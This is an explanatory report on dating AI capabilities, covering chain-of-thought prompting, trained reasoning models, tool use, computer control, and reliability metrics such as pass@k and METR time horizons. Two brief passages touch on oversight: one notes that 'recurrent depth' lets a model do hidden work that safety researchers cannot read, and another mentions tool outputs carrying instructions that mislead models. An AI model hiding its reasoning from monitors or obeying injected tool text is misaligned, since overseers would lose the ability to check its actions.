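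They then compared different prompts on the easier set. The one from Reynolds and McDonell scored 72.2%, so a prompt published more than a year earlier would have done nearly as well. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing.

Kojima's paper shows that by May 2022 an ordinary user could get most of the benefit by typing one sentence. The players of 2020 had used a fictional character and a conversation, which took more work. The paper does not show that the same sentence would have worked on the GPT-3 of 2020. Its main experiment used a later version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, which may have made the model more responsive to the sentence.

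### Chat products that showed their working

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following April, in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Jiuhai Chen and colleagues reported that the prompting was mostly unnecessary for arithmetic. ChatGPT wrote out the steps without being asked, and adding Kojima's sentence no longer improved its answers. The sentence still helped on some other kinds of reasoning. Chen and colleagues thought it plausible that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on arithmetic problems with written solutions.

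This means chain of thought became the default for arithmetic by April 2023 at the latest, and possibly the day ChatGPT came out. The change was probably more gradual for other tasks. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2025 piece by Maini about non-reasoning OpenAI models that began "thinking out loud" between June 2023 and August 2025.

A default of this kind is easy to overlook because no company announces it. People who used ChatGPT for homework in 2023 saw it work through their sums and had no reason to think this had ever been a prompting trick. A historian who relied on product announcements would skip from the papers of 2022 to September 2024 and miss the period when the public first got used to seeing written steps.

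### Models trained to reason at length

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In that chain the model could try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI reported that o1 improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. IEEE Spectrum links the industry's interest in such models to signs that making models larger was bringing smaller gains.

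OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74%, but the public could not yet use the model that scored 74%. In September 2024, paying ChatGPT subscribers got an early version called o1-preview, which scored about 45% on the same exam, and the full o1 followed in December. Long reasoning was not the default at launch, since subscribers had to select o1-preview from a menu, and at first they could send it only 30 messages a week.

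The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download its parameters or use it for free in DeepSeek's chat app by pressing a button marked DeepThink. January 2025 is therefore a good date for when long reasoning became available for free. Users could also read R1's full chain of thought, whereas OpenAI showed only a summary of o1's.

DeepSeek also published its method, including an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it rewarded a base model for correct answers in a set format without first training it on examples of worked reasoning. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its written reasoning grew much longer. People still dispute whether this kind of training creates an ability or brings out one that the base model already had. Either way, R1 showed that another company could produce a model comparable to o1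 within about four months of o1's announcement.

### Routing, and how many people used it

OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a reasoning model at the end of January 2025. They had to press a button marked "Reason" to use it, and hardly any of them did.

GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, was meant to remove this step. It came with a router, software that sends each message either to a fast model or to one that reasons at length, so users no longer needed to know that reasoning models existed. The routing depends partly on how difficult the request looks and on phrases like "think hard about this".

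A few days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the standard paid plan, it had risen from 7% to 24%.

Before the change, free users had been able to use a reasoning model for six months, but on a typical day more than 99% of them did not. The date of public availability would be badly misleading for anyone studying how reasoning models affected schoolwork or office work in that period.

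Altman gave these figures within days of the launch, when many people were trying GPT-5 out of curiosity. They count users, so someone who sent one hard question counts the same as someone who sent fifty. They also don't separate messages that the router sent to the reasoning model from those for which the user chose it. Although the router was the default from August 2025, 93% of free users still didn't use a reasoning model on a given day.

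In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had withdrawn automatic routing for free users and those on its cheapest paid plan. Their messages now went to the fast model by default. A default is a business decision as well as a technical one, and long reasoning costs more to run. Someone dating an ability by default behaviour therefore needs to say which users had the default, and may need to give an end date as well as a start date.

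By 2026 few people doubted that reasoning models could do difficult work. Quanta Magazine noted in July that quotation marks around "reasoning" had been more common in 2024. It said they could now look churlish, after a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt that May.

The written steps may be becoming less important. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026), quoting TechCrunch, said that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth". In general, a model with recurrent depth passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text, so it can do extra work on a problem without writing that work down. This worries safety researchers because they check what a model is doing partly by reading its written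 steps.

### One ingredient or two?

IEEE Spectrum treats chain of thought as a single technique that underlies o3 (a successor to o1), R1 and the reasoning models from Google and Anthropic. There is a good case for this. In both 2020 and 2024, the model did better because it wrote intermediate text. Developers would have had little reason to train a model to reason at length without knowing that written steps helped. On this view, o1 improved a technique people had been using for four years.

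The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o, however, suggests that o1's gain came from more than writing out steps. GPT-4o already wrote out its steps when given a maths problem, but it averaged only 12% on the AIME, compared with 74% for o1. The difference most likely came from o1's training in how to use a long chain of thought.

Users in 2020 could ask GPT-3 to explain its working, and it would do so for a few lines, often with mistakes. No prompt that anyone found got it to pursue a hard problem for pages and recover from its own errors. A defender of the single-ingredient view could argue that o1 just did more of the same thing, with longer and better steps that it checked more often. That may be a fair description of o1, but users in 2020 had no way to get more of it from GPT-3.

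It seems better to date written steps that a prompt can draw out separately from long reasoning that comes from training, since they arrived about four years apart and made different things possible. Recurrent depth would also need its own date. It would not count as chain of thought under the definition used so far, because the model doesn't write the extra work down.

Dividing ingredients like this is risky. If the divisions are fine enough, someone looking back at a year when AI suddenly became more useful can always find a refinement that appeared just before and call it the missing piece. The division between prompted steps and trained reasoning is less vulnerable to this because it rests on a difference in how people obtained the ability and on a comparison between two models on the same exam. Even so, an analyst should settle on the list of ingredients before looking at how usefulness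 changed over time.

The table below gives dates for both. The reliability row uses a threshold of 50% on one test for each ingredient. That threshold is only an illustration, chosen after the results were known.

| Criterion | Written steps from a prompt | Long reasoning from training |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | July 2020. AI Dungeon players and early GPT-3 users got correct answers by having a character explain its working. | September 2024. OpenAI published o1's results. |
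| Reliability threshold (50%) | April 2022. With eight worked examples in the prompt, PaLM solved 56.9% of GSM8K. | September 2024. The full o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, though the preview that subscribers could use scored about 45%. |
| Internal availability | May 2020 at the latest. OpenAI's staff had GPT-3 before its users did, whether or not they knew of the trick. | Some time before September 2024. OpenAI tested o1 before announcing it. |
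| Public availability | July 2020. Anyone could reach GPT-3 through AI Dungeon's paid tier or its free trial. | September 2024 for ChatGPT subscribers, who got o1-preview. January 2025 for everyone else, with R1. |
| Default behaviour | April 2023 at the latest, for arithmetic. Chen and colleagues found ChatGPT writing steps without a request. | August 2025, when GPT-5's router began choosing for the user. OpenAI withdrew it for free users that December. |

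## Tool use, from research systems to products

AI Dungeon players could get worked solutions from GPT-3 just by typing, but they could not get it to look up the day's weather because the game did not connect the model to a weather service. Tool use requires a model that can generate a request and a program that carries it out, and the two have separate histories.

To use tools, a model has to select one when it would help, write a request in a format the software accepts, and use the result. On longer tasks, it also has to try something else when a call fails and make many calls that build on earlier ones. Models gained these abilities at different times, so a single date for "tool use" usually applies to only one of them.

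### One call, step by step

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot, "What's the weather like in Boston?" The developer has already described a function to the model, named get_current_weather, with blanks for the location and the unit of temperature. The model writes a short piece of structured text instead of an answer, giving the function's name with "Boston" and "fahrenheit" in the blanks.

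The model then stops. The developer's own code runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which then continues (Willison, 2023). If the weather service returns 54 degrees and rain, the code adds that text to the conversation, and the model's reply can include advice to take an umbrella.

A tool call can go wrong in many ways. The model might misspell the function's name, or look up the weather when the user asked about Boston's history. It might ignore the 54 degrees the service returned and guess. If the service rejects "Boston" because it requires a state as well, the model needs to try again with "Boston, Massachusetts". To tell a user which of five cities will be driest this weekend, the model needs to make five calls and compare the results.

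### WebGPT, ReAct and Toolformer

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists several earlier projects that connected language models to tools. One is an October 2021 maths paper by Karl Cobbe's team at OpenAI, in which the model used a calculator. This is about as simple as tool use gets, since the model only has to write out a sum.

Two months later Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model read a summary of the current page and replied with one command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll, or quote a passage. It could take up to 100 actions before it had to write an answer. Invalid commands had no effect but still counted towards the limit.

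Nakano and colleagues taught the model the commands by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 human choices between pairs of the model's answers and trained a second model to predict those choices. On questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, judges preferred the system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

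That is a strong result for 2021, though it took a lot of computation. The winning system wrote 64 answers to every question and submitted the one the second model rated highest. Judges preferred answers chosen this way to single answers from the model that wrote them 68% of the time.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model could use tools without extra training. The researchers put one to six worked examples in the prompt of Google's PaLM. In each, a person had written thoughts between the actions, such as what to search for next and why. PaLM then continued in the same style on a new problem.

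Questions in the HotpotQA test require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. PaLM answered 27.4% correctly with a simple Wikipedia search tool and 29.4% with chain of thought and no tool. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures with the tool. In 23% of them, a search had returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including cases where the model repeated the same thought and action in a loop. So in October 2022 PaLM could write valid tool calls and often use the results, but it was bad at recovering from errors.

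ReAct did better in ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds and uses objects in a simulated house. PaLM completed 71% of the games when it wrote thoughts between actions, and 45% when it only acted. The 71% came from the best of six prompts, and the average was 57%. In a simulated online shop, ReAct met all the customer's requirements 40% of the time, compared with 59.6% for expert human shoppers.

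*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the ALFWorld result. It attributes the success to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the test problems, and reports that even swapping in synonyms could affect performance. If this is right, October 2022 is still a good date for a demonstration of tool use, though not for when it became dependable.

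Schick and colleagues worked on getting a model to recognise when to call a tool. They started with GPT-J, a fairly small open model, and showed it a few examples of tool calls. GPT-J then inserted possible calls into a large collection of web text, and software carried them out. Most of these calls were useless, so the team kept a call only if it passed this test:

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's error in predicting the next words when it can see the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result. τ is the minimum improvement the team chose for keeping a call. In one example, a sentence says that 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A calculator result of 0.29 just before "29%" makes that number much easier to predict, so the call stays in. The team then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls.

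The resulting model, Toolformer, solved 40.4% of the problems in ASDiv, a set of maths word problems. It solved 14.8% with its tools switched off. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, solved 14.0%.

Toolformer had limited independence in using tools. When it generated text in the usual way, by choosing the most likely next token, it called a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in one general-knowledge test. The researchers changed the rule so that it would start a call whenever the marker for one was among the ten most likely next tokens. It then called a tool on every question, and its score rose from 19.3% to 26.3%. Toolformer also couldn't feed one tool's output into another or refine a search that returned poor results, and small changes in a question's wording could affect whether it called a tool.

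By February 2023, researchers had demonstrated most parts of tool use, but in different systems. WebGPT could take many actions in a row in the one browser it had trained on, while Toolformer could choose among five tools but made at most one call per question.

### From plugins to models that choose their own tools

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), these included a web browser, a code interpreter that could run Python programs, and connections to companies such as Expedia and Instacart. The user chose which plugins to enable. ChatGPT's software then added their documentation to the prompt, and the model used it to determine when and how to call them.

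At first only people admitted from a waitlist could use plugins. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, browsing and third-party plugins began rolling out to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 12 May, and the code interpreter followed on 6 July. Subscribers had to turn on each feature in their settings.

OpenAI disabled browsing on 3 July because it could display content in ways the company didn't want, such as reproducing the full text of a web page on request. The feature came back on 27 September, though in mid-October subscribers still had to pick it from a menu. A single date of public availability leaves out this twelve-week gap, which had nothing to do with how well the model could browse.

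OpenAI released function calling to developers on 13 June 2023. It had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to detect when a function was needed and to write the call in the right format. Developers had already been experimenting with connecting their own tools to the models, and OpenAI presented function calling as a more reliable way to do so.

OpenAI gave no success rate, so a reliability date has to come from another source. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) includes results on TAU-bench, a test of tool use by AI agents. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 69.2% on the retail tasks and 46.0% on the airline tasks. With a 50% threshold, the model's tool use would count as present for the retail tasks but not for the airline tasks.

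Until November 2024, developers had to write a separate connector for each data source they wanted a model to reach, so connecting ten AI products to twenty data sources could take 200 connectors. That month, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced an open standard that products and data sources could both follow, so thirty pieces of software would be enough, one for each product and each source. OpenAI added support for the standard to ChatGPT on 4 June 2025, at first only in its deep research feature.

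The protocol made it much easier to give models access to tools, though it didn't make any model more capable. If AI became more useful in 2025 partly for this reason, a chart of model releases would not show that cause.

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models it had trained with reinforcement learning to use tools. OpenAI (2025) says the training covered both how and when to use a tool. To answer a question about how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, the models can search for utility data, write a program to forecast usage and graph the result. If a search turns up too little, the models can try another.

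Users no longer had to ask for a tool or pick one from a list, but they still had to pick the model. Subscribers could choose o3 or o4-mini from a menu, and free users could try o4-mini by pressing a button marked "Think". Tool use therefore became the default within these models in April 2025, but not for everyone who opened ChatGPT.

### Controlling a computer

A model can also operate a computer the way a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Software takes a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click at a certain position, and the software carries it out and takes another screenshot. This lets a model use programs that nobody has adapted for it.

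In 2017, three years before GPT-3, Tianlin Shi and colleagues published World of Bits, a set of web-based tasks for testing agents that used a mouse and keyboard. They trained agents that could complete some of the tasks. 2017 could therefore be the earliest date for "AI can use a computer", although these agents had learned particular tasks and could not have done an ordinary office job.

*OSWorld* (2024) introduced a much broader test of 369 tasks in real desktop software. People typically complete about 72% of them, according to *Claude Controls Computers*, an article about Anthropic's first product of this kind.

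Anthropic released that product to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on OSWorld using screenshots alone, while the next-best system scored 7.8%. Claude scored 22.0% when allowed more steps. *Claude Controls Computers* describes the 14.9% score as the result of 15 attempts. That would make the score much less impressive, but Anthropic's wording suggests that 15 was the limit on steps within a single attempt.

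The public could therefore use the ability while it still failed about six times out of seven. Anthropic called it experimental and error-prone, and said the model had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming.

Scores rose quickly after that. gentic.news lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 62.9%, and Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 73.1% in April 2026. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists GPT-5.4 at 75%. By 1 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results. The best agent system, which combined a model with other software, scored 90.2%.

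Spring 2026 is a reasonable date for when models matched the human score, about a year and a half after the beta, but the date can't be much more exact. On a test of 369 tasks, a score near 72% has a standard error of roughly 2.3 percentage points, so 73.1% is not clearly better than the human figure. The later scores also come from OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 rebuild of the test that fixed more than 300 bugs, according to gentic.news, while the human figure dates from before the rebuild.

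Grading errors add more uncertainty. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The agent had actually succeeded in 10.7% of them, and the task was broken in another 4.7%. If the 10.7% rate held for OSWorld, a model with a reported score of 70% would have completed about 73% of the tasks. But the human score might need correcting too, and Qian checked only failures, so the audit can't show how many runs were wrongly marked as successes.

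Qian also found that most of the genuine failures came from poor planning or not checking results, and fewer from faulty execution such as clicking in the wrong place. In 2024 Anthropic had warned about scrolling and dragging. The simpler physical skills seem to have improved first, while recovering from errors and completing long chains of actions seem to remain harder.

Stricter or longer tests make the date later again. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals as well as on the final outcome, and Claude Opus 5 got 75.7%, down from 83.4% on OSWorld. A newer edition, OSWorld 2.0, gives partial credit for unfinished work. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit, but at 41.7% when only complete successes count. Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes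 per task.

A capability can be publicly available without being on by default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* describe a mid-2026 release for Windows that lets Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, control the computer whenever a task requires it, once the user has installed a plugin. OpenAI did not offer this in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland at launch, so a worker in London and a worker in New York could give different dates for the same ability in the same model. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and have their own computer in the cloud. A user has to create one, and the feature is off by default for Enterprise customers.

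### How much could have been latent

GPT-3 had some of the skills needed for tool use before anyone built the tools. Nakano and colleagues point out that it could already read a passage and compose an answer from it. They think it needed training to use their browser only because it didn't know the format of the commands.

A few examples in the prompt were enough to teach a model even the format of tool calls. Yao and colleagues taught PaLM this way, and Schick and colleagues used the same method to have GPT-J write calls before fine-tuning it. A user in 2020 might have got GPT-3 to use search by showing it examples of a search command, running the searches by hand and typing in the results. There is less reason to think that these early models could already recover from errors or make long chains of calls. ReAct's loops and Toolformer's missed calls suggest that they could not, and OpenAI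 used extensive training to get both abilities in o3.

What a model can do in a product also depends on what the company allows. OpenAI built the first ChatGPT browser to retrieve pages but not submit forms, and it gave the code interpreter no internet access. Perhaps the model of March 2023 could have filled in a booking form correctly, but the product didn't let it submit one. OpenAI also advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before a model sent an email or bought anything, partly because text returned by a tool can contain instructions that mislead the model. When a product later starts making bookings, the model may have improved, or the company may just have decided to allow it.

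Tool use is easier to date than chain of thought in one respect. Someone may still find a prompt that shows an older model could already reason in written steps, but a system that combines a model with a browser can't be older than the connection between them, and engineers usually know when they built that connection.

The table uses the same illustrative 50% threshold as the table for chain of thought.

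| Criterion | Calling tools | Controlling a computer |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | October 2021 at the latest, with a calculator. December 2021 for long chains of browsing, with WebGPT. | 2017, when agents learned web tasks in World of Bits. |
| Reliability threshold (50%) | October 2024 at the latest on TAU-bench's retail tasks. The same model was still below 50% on the airline tasks. | September 2025 at the latest on OSWorld, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models matched the human score of about 72% in spring 2026. |
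| Internal availability | Before December 2021. OpenAI's researchers had WebGPT before they published it. | Before October 2024. Anthropic's staff had the ability before the beta. |
| Public availability | May 2023, when all ChatGPT Plus subscribers began to get browsing and plugins. People on the waitlist began to get them in March. | October 2024, for developers using Anthropic's beta. |
| Default behaviour | April 2025, for people who had selected o3 or o4-mini. | No general default by autumn 2026. Codex could choose to control a Windows computer once the user had installed a plugin. |

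## Repeated trials: where a reliability threshold puts the date

In the tables for chain of thought and tool use, an ability counts as present once a model succeeds half the time. Most employers would expect a worker to succeed more often than that. A stricter threshold gives a later date, and the delay can be long because small errors compound.

In the earlier five-step example, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raised the chance of finishing from 59% to 95%. Over fifty steps, the same improvement raises it from about 0.5% to 60%. So a gain that looks modest per step can turn a model that almost never finishes a long job into one that usually does.

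This arithmetic assumes that one wrong step ruins the task and that nobody corrects the mistake. A model that corrects its own mistakes can do much better, and this ability matters more as tasks get longer.

### At least one success, or all of them

Researchers who run a model several times on the same task can report the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, called pass@k, or the chance that all *k* succeed, called pass^k. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts don't affect one another, then:

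pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A model with a 1% success rate has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 tries (pass@256), while a model with a 90% success rate has only a 43% chance of eight successes in a row. A laboratory that reports pass@256 could therefore announce an ability years before a bank that needs eight successes in a row would count it as present.

Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each, and found at least one working solution for 70.2% of them with 100 attempts at each. Under a 50% threshold, Codex would count as having the ability with 100 attempts per problem but not with one.

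Counting a success when any of 100 programs works is fair if the user has tests that identify the working one. Otherwise the user has to find it among the failures. Researchers also use pass@k to look for abilities that base models rarely show.

Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with TAU-bench, the test behind the reliability date for calling tools. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for just under 25% of them. That was still far more than the 2% the formula would predict if every task had been equally hard.

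The formulas apply to one task at a time, and reliability varies between tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. Among software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

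If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average would be 50% and its pass^8 about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have the same average but a pass^8 of 0.4%. A user who could tell in advance which third of the tasks GPT-5 always gets right could rely on it for those immediately, even though its average would put off most buyers.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

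*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones lacked it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of examples, including a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers on which small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero and the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. If abilities arrive this suddenly, the choice of threshold hardly affects the date, because a model goes from failing nearly all thresholds to passing many of them at once.

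Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets credit for a five-digit answer only when all five digits are right, raising its accuracy per digit from 50% to 70% raises its score from 3% to 17%. A similar improvement in accuracy, from 80% to 99%, raises the score from 33% to 95%.

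"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and scores then improved smoothly with model size. Asking many more questions also made the improvement look smoother, because the smaller models were right slightly more often than chance, which a short test could not detect. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that had supplied many of the examples of sudden jumps in ability, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

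Wei replied in a blog post that people often want exactly the right answer, and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues made a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level. This held even with partial credit, so scoring does not explain every jump.

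Chance may explain some sudden jumps in capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small networks many times, changing only the random starting values. Networks of the same size tended either to learn a task well or to fail to learn it, and the likelihood of learning it rose gradually with size. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so a jump between two releases may partly reflect a lucky training run.

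*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, the 2026 paper that requires a minimum probability of success, describes experiments in which models were trained on single algebraic operations and then tested on problems that combined several. Success on the longer problems closely followed the combined probability of getting each step right.

I give Schaeffer's point more weight when asking what happened inside a model, since a steep rise in an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence of a sudden change there. It matters less to a customer who needs the whole answer, because the number of usable answers did rise steeply, regardless of how accuracy per digit changed.

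### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below a fixed level. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Most benchmarks instead report a success rate on a fixed set of tasks.

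The current set, which METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays experienced professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a mean of two hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it mostly uses estimates. It had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

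The model attempts each task about six to eight times, with software that gives it tools. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR takes the 80% horizon from the point where the same curve crosses 80%. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster.

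In a March post on its statistical choices, METR (2026) estimates a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate and attributes its width to a shortage of tasks hard enough for the newest models. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

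Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In November they estimated that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Because the tasks changed, the difference between 12 and 27 hours does not measure progress since February.

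The 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Growth has been faster in recent years, but the estimated rate depends on the starting year and the tasks.

The doubling time is still more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

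At the November rate, an error of that size would move the date of a twelve-hour horizon by about four months. It would not change the delay between the 50% and 80% dates if it affected tasks of all lengths equally.

### From 50% to 80%, in months

In its March post, METR reports that correcting for noise in the task lengths raises the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes, which implies an uncorrected figure of about 70 minutes. The 50% horizon of 12 hours is about ten times as long, a difference of 3.4 doublings.

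Suppose both horizons keep doubling at the same rate. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks half the time. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would complete them 80% of the time about 12 months later, in early 2027. At seven months per doubling, reaching 80% would take about 24 months, until early 2028.

Past results provide a rough check without assuming a doubling time. In METR's January figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and o3, released that April, reached 121 minutes. Models therefore began to complete 70-minute tasks half the time around then. Opus 4.6 completed them 80% of the time in February 2026, ten to twelve months later. An earlier model may have reached 80%, in which case the delay was shorter.

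The delay also depends on how steep the curve is. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that should have been very easy, and such failures flatten the curve. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. The gap between the two horizons shrank to about 2.2 doublings, or eight months at the faster rate.

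METR also tried a version in which every model has the same β, and it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any of the others. It implies a gap of about 2.4 doublings for Opus 4.6, which is nine months at the faster rate and 17 months at the slower one. A common β also means that the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, which gives some support to the assumption that both grow equally fast.

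However, equal growth in time horizons may not mean equal growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

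o1 appeared during a period when METR's time horizon estimates rose from 5 or 6 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Much of that rise was in the range where longer tasks were hardly any harder, so it probably overstates how much the models' underlying ability changed.

### Why the 99% date is weak

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. With the February figures for Opus 4.6, β is about 0.6, and the delays are as follows.

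| Success rate | Task length for Opus 4.6 | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 0 | None | None |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5.3 | 19 months | 37 months |
| 98% | 1 minute | 9.4 | 34 months | 66 months |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 11.1 | 40 months | 78 months |

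The figures in the last two rows are little more than arithmetic. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that the data cannot support a 99% horizon. The curve has only two parameters, so results on tasks that a model usually fails also affect the curve's shape where the model nearly always succeeds.

Another plausible curve comes from Toby Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), which suggests that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Under that rule, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, more than thirty times the figure in the table. The delay at the faster rate would be 22 months instead of 40. Ord's rule fits Opus 4.6 poorly at 80%, where it predicts nearly four hours, but the comparison shows that the 99% date depends heavily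 on the choice of formula.

High reliability is hard to measure. Someone who wants to be 95% confident that a model succeeds at least half the time needs to see five straight successes. For a success rate of at least 80% they need 14, and for 99% about 300. METR likewise estimates that it would need around 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, nearly all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

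People might not do well by this standard either. METR cites research suggesting that humans fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 tries.

### Whether agents have become more consistent

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks and measured reliability separately from average accuracy. Their twelve measures covered whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, whether it can handle small changes to the task, whether its failures can be predicted, and how much harm those failures do. Recent models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable.

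That finding is compatible with METR's statement that the 50% and 80% horizons show very similar trends. As models improve, they complete tasks 80% of the time that they once completed half the time. Meanwhile they take on harder tasks, where they can be as erratic as earlier models were on easier ones. Consistency also needs to be considered separately from success, because an agent that fails the same task every time is perfectly consistent but useless.

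Results from ordinary work look worse than METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. An extrapolation of METR's trend put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

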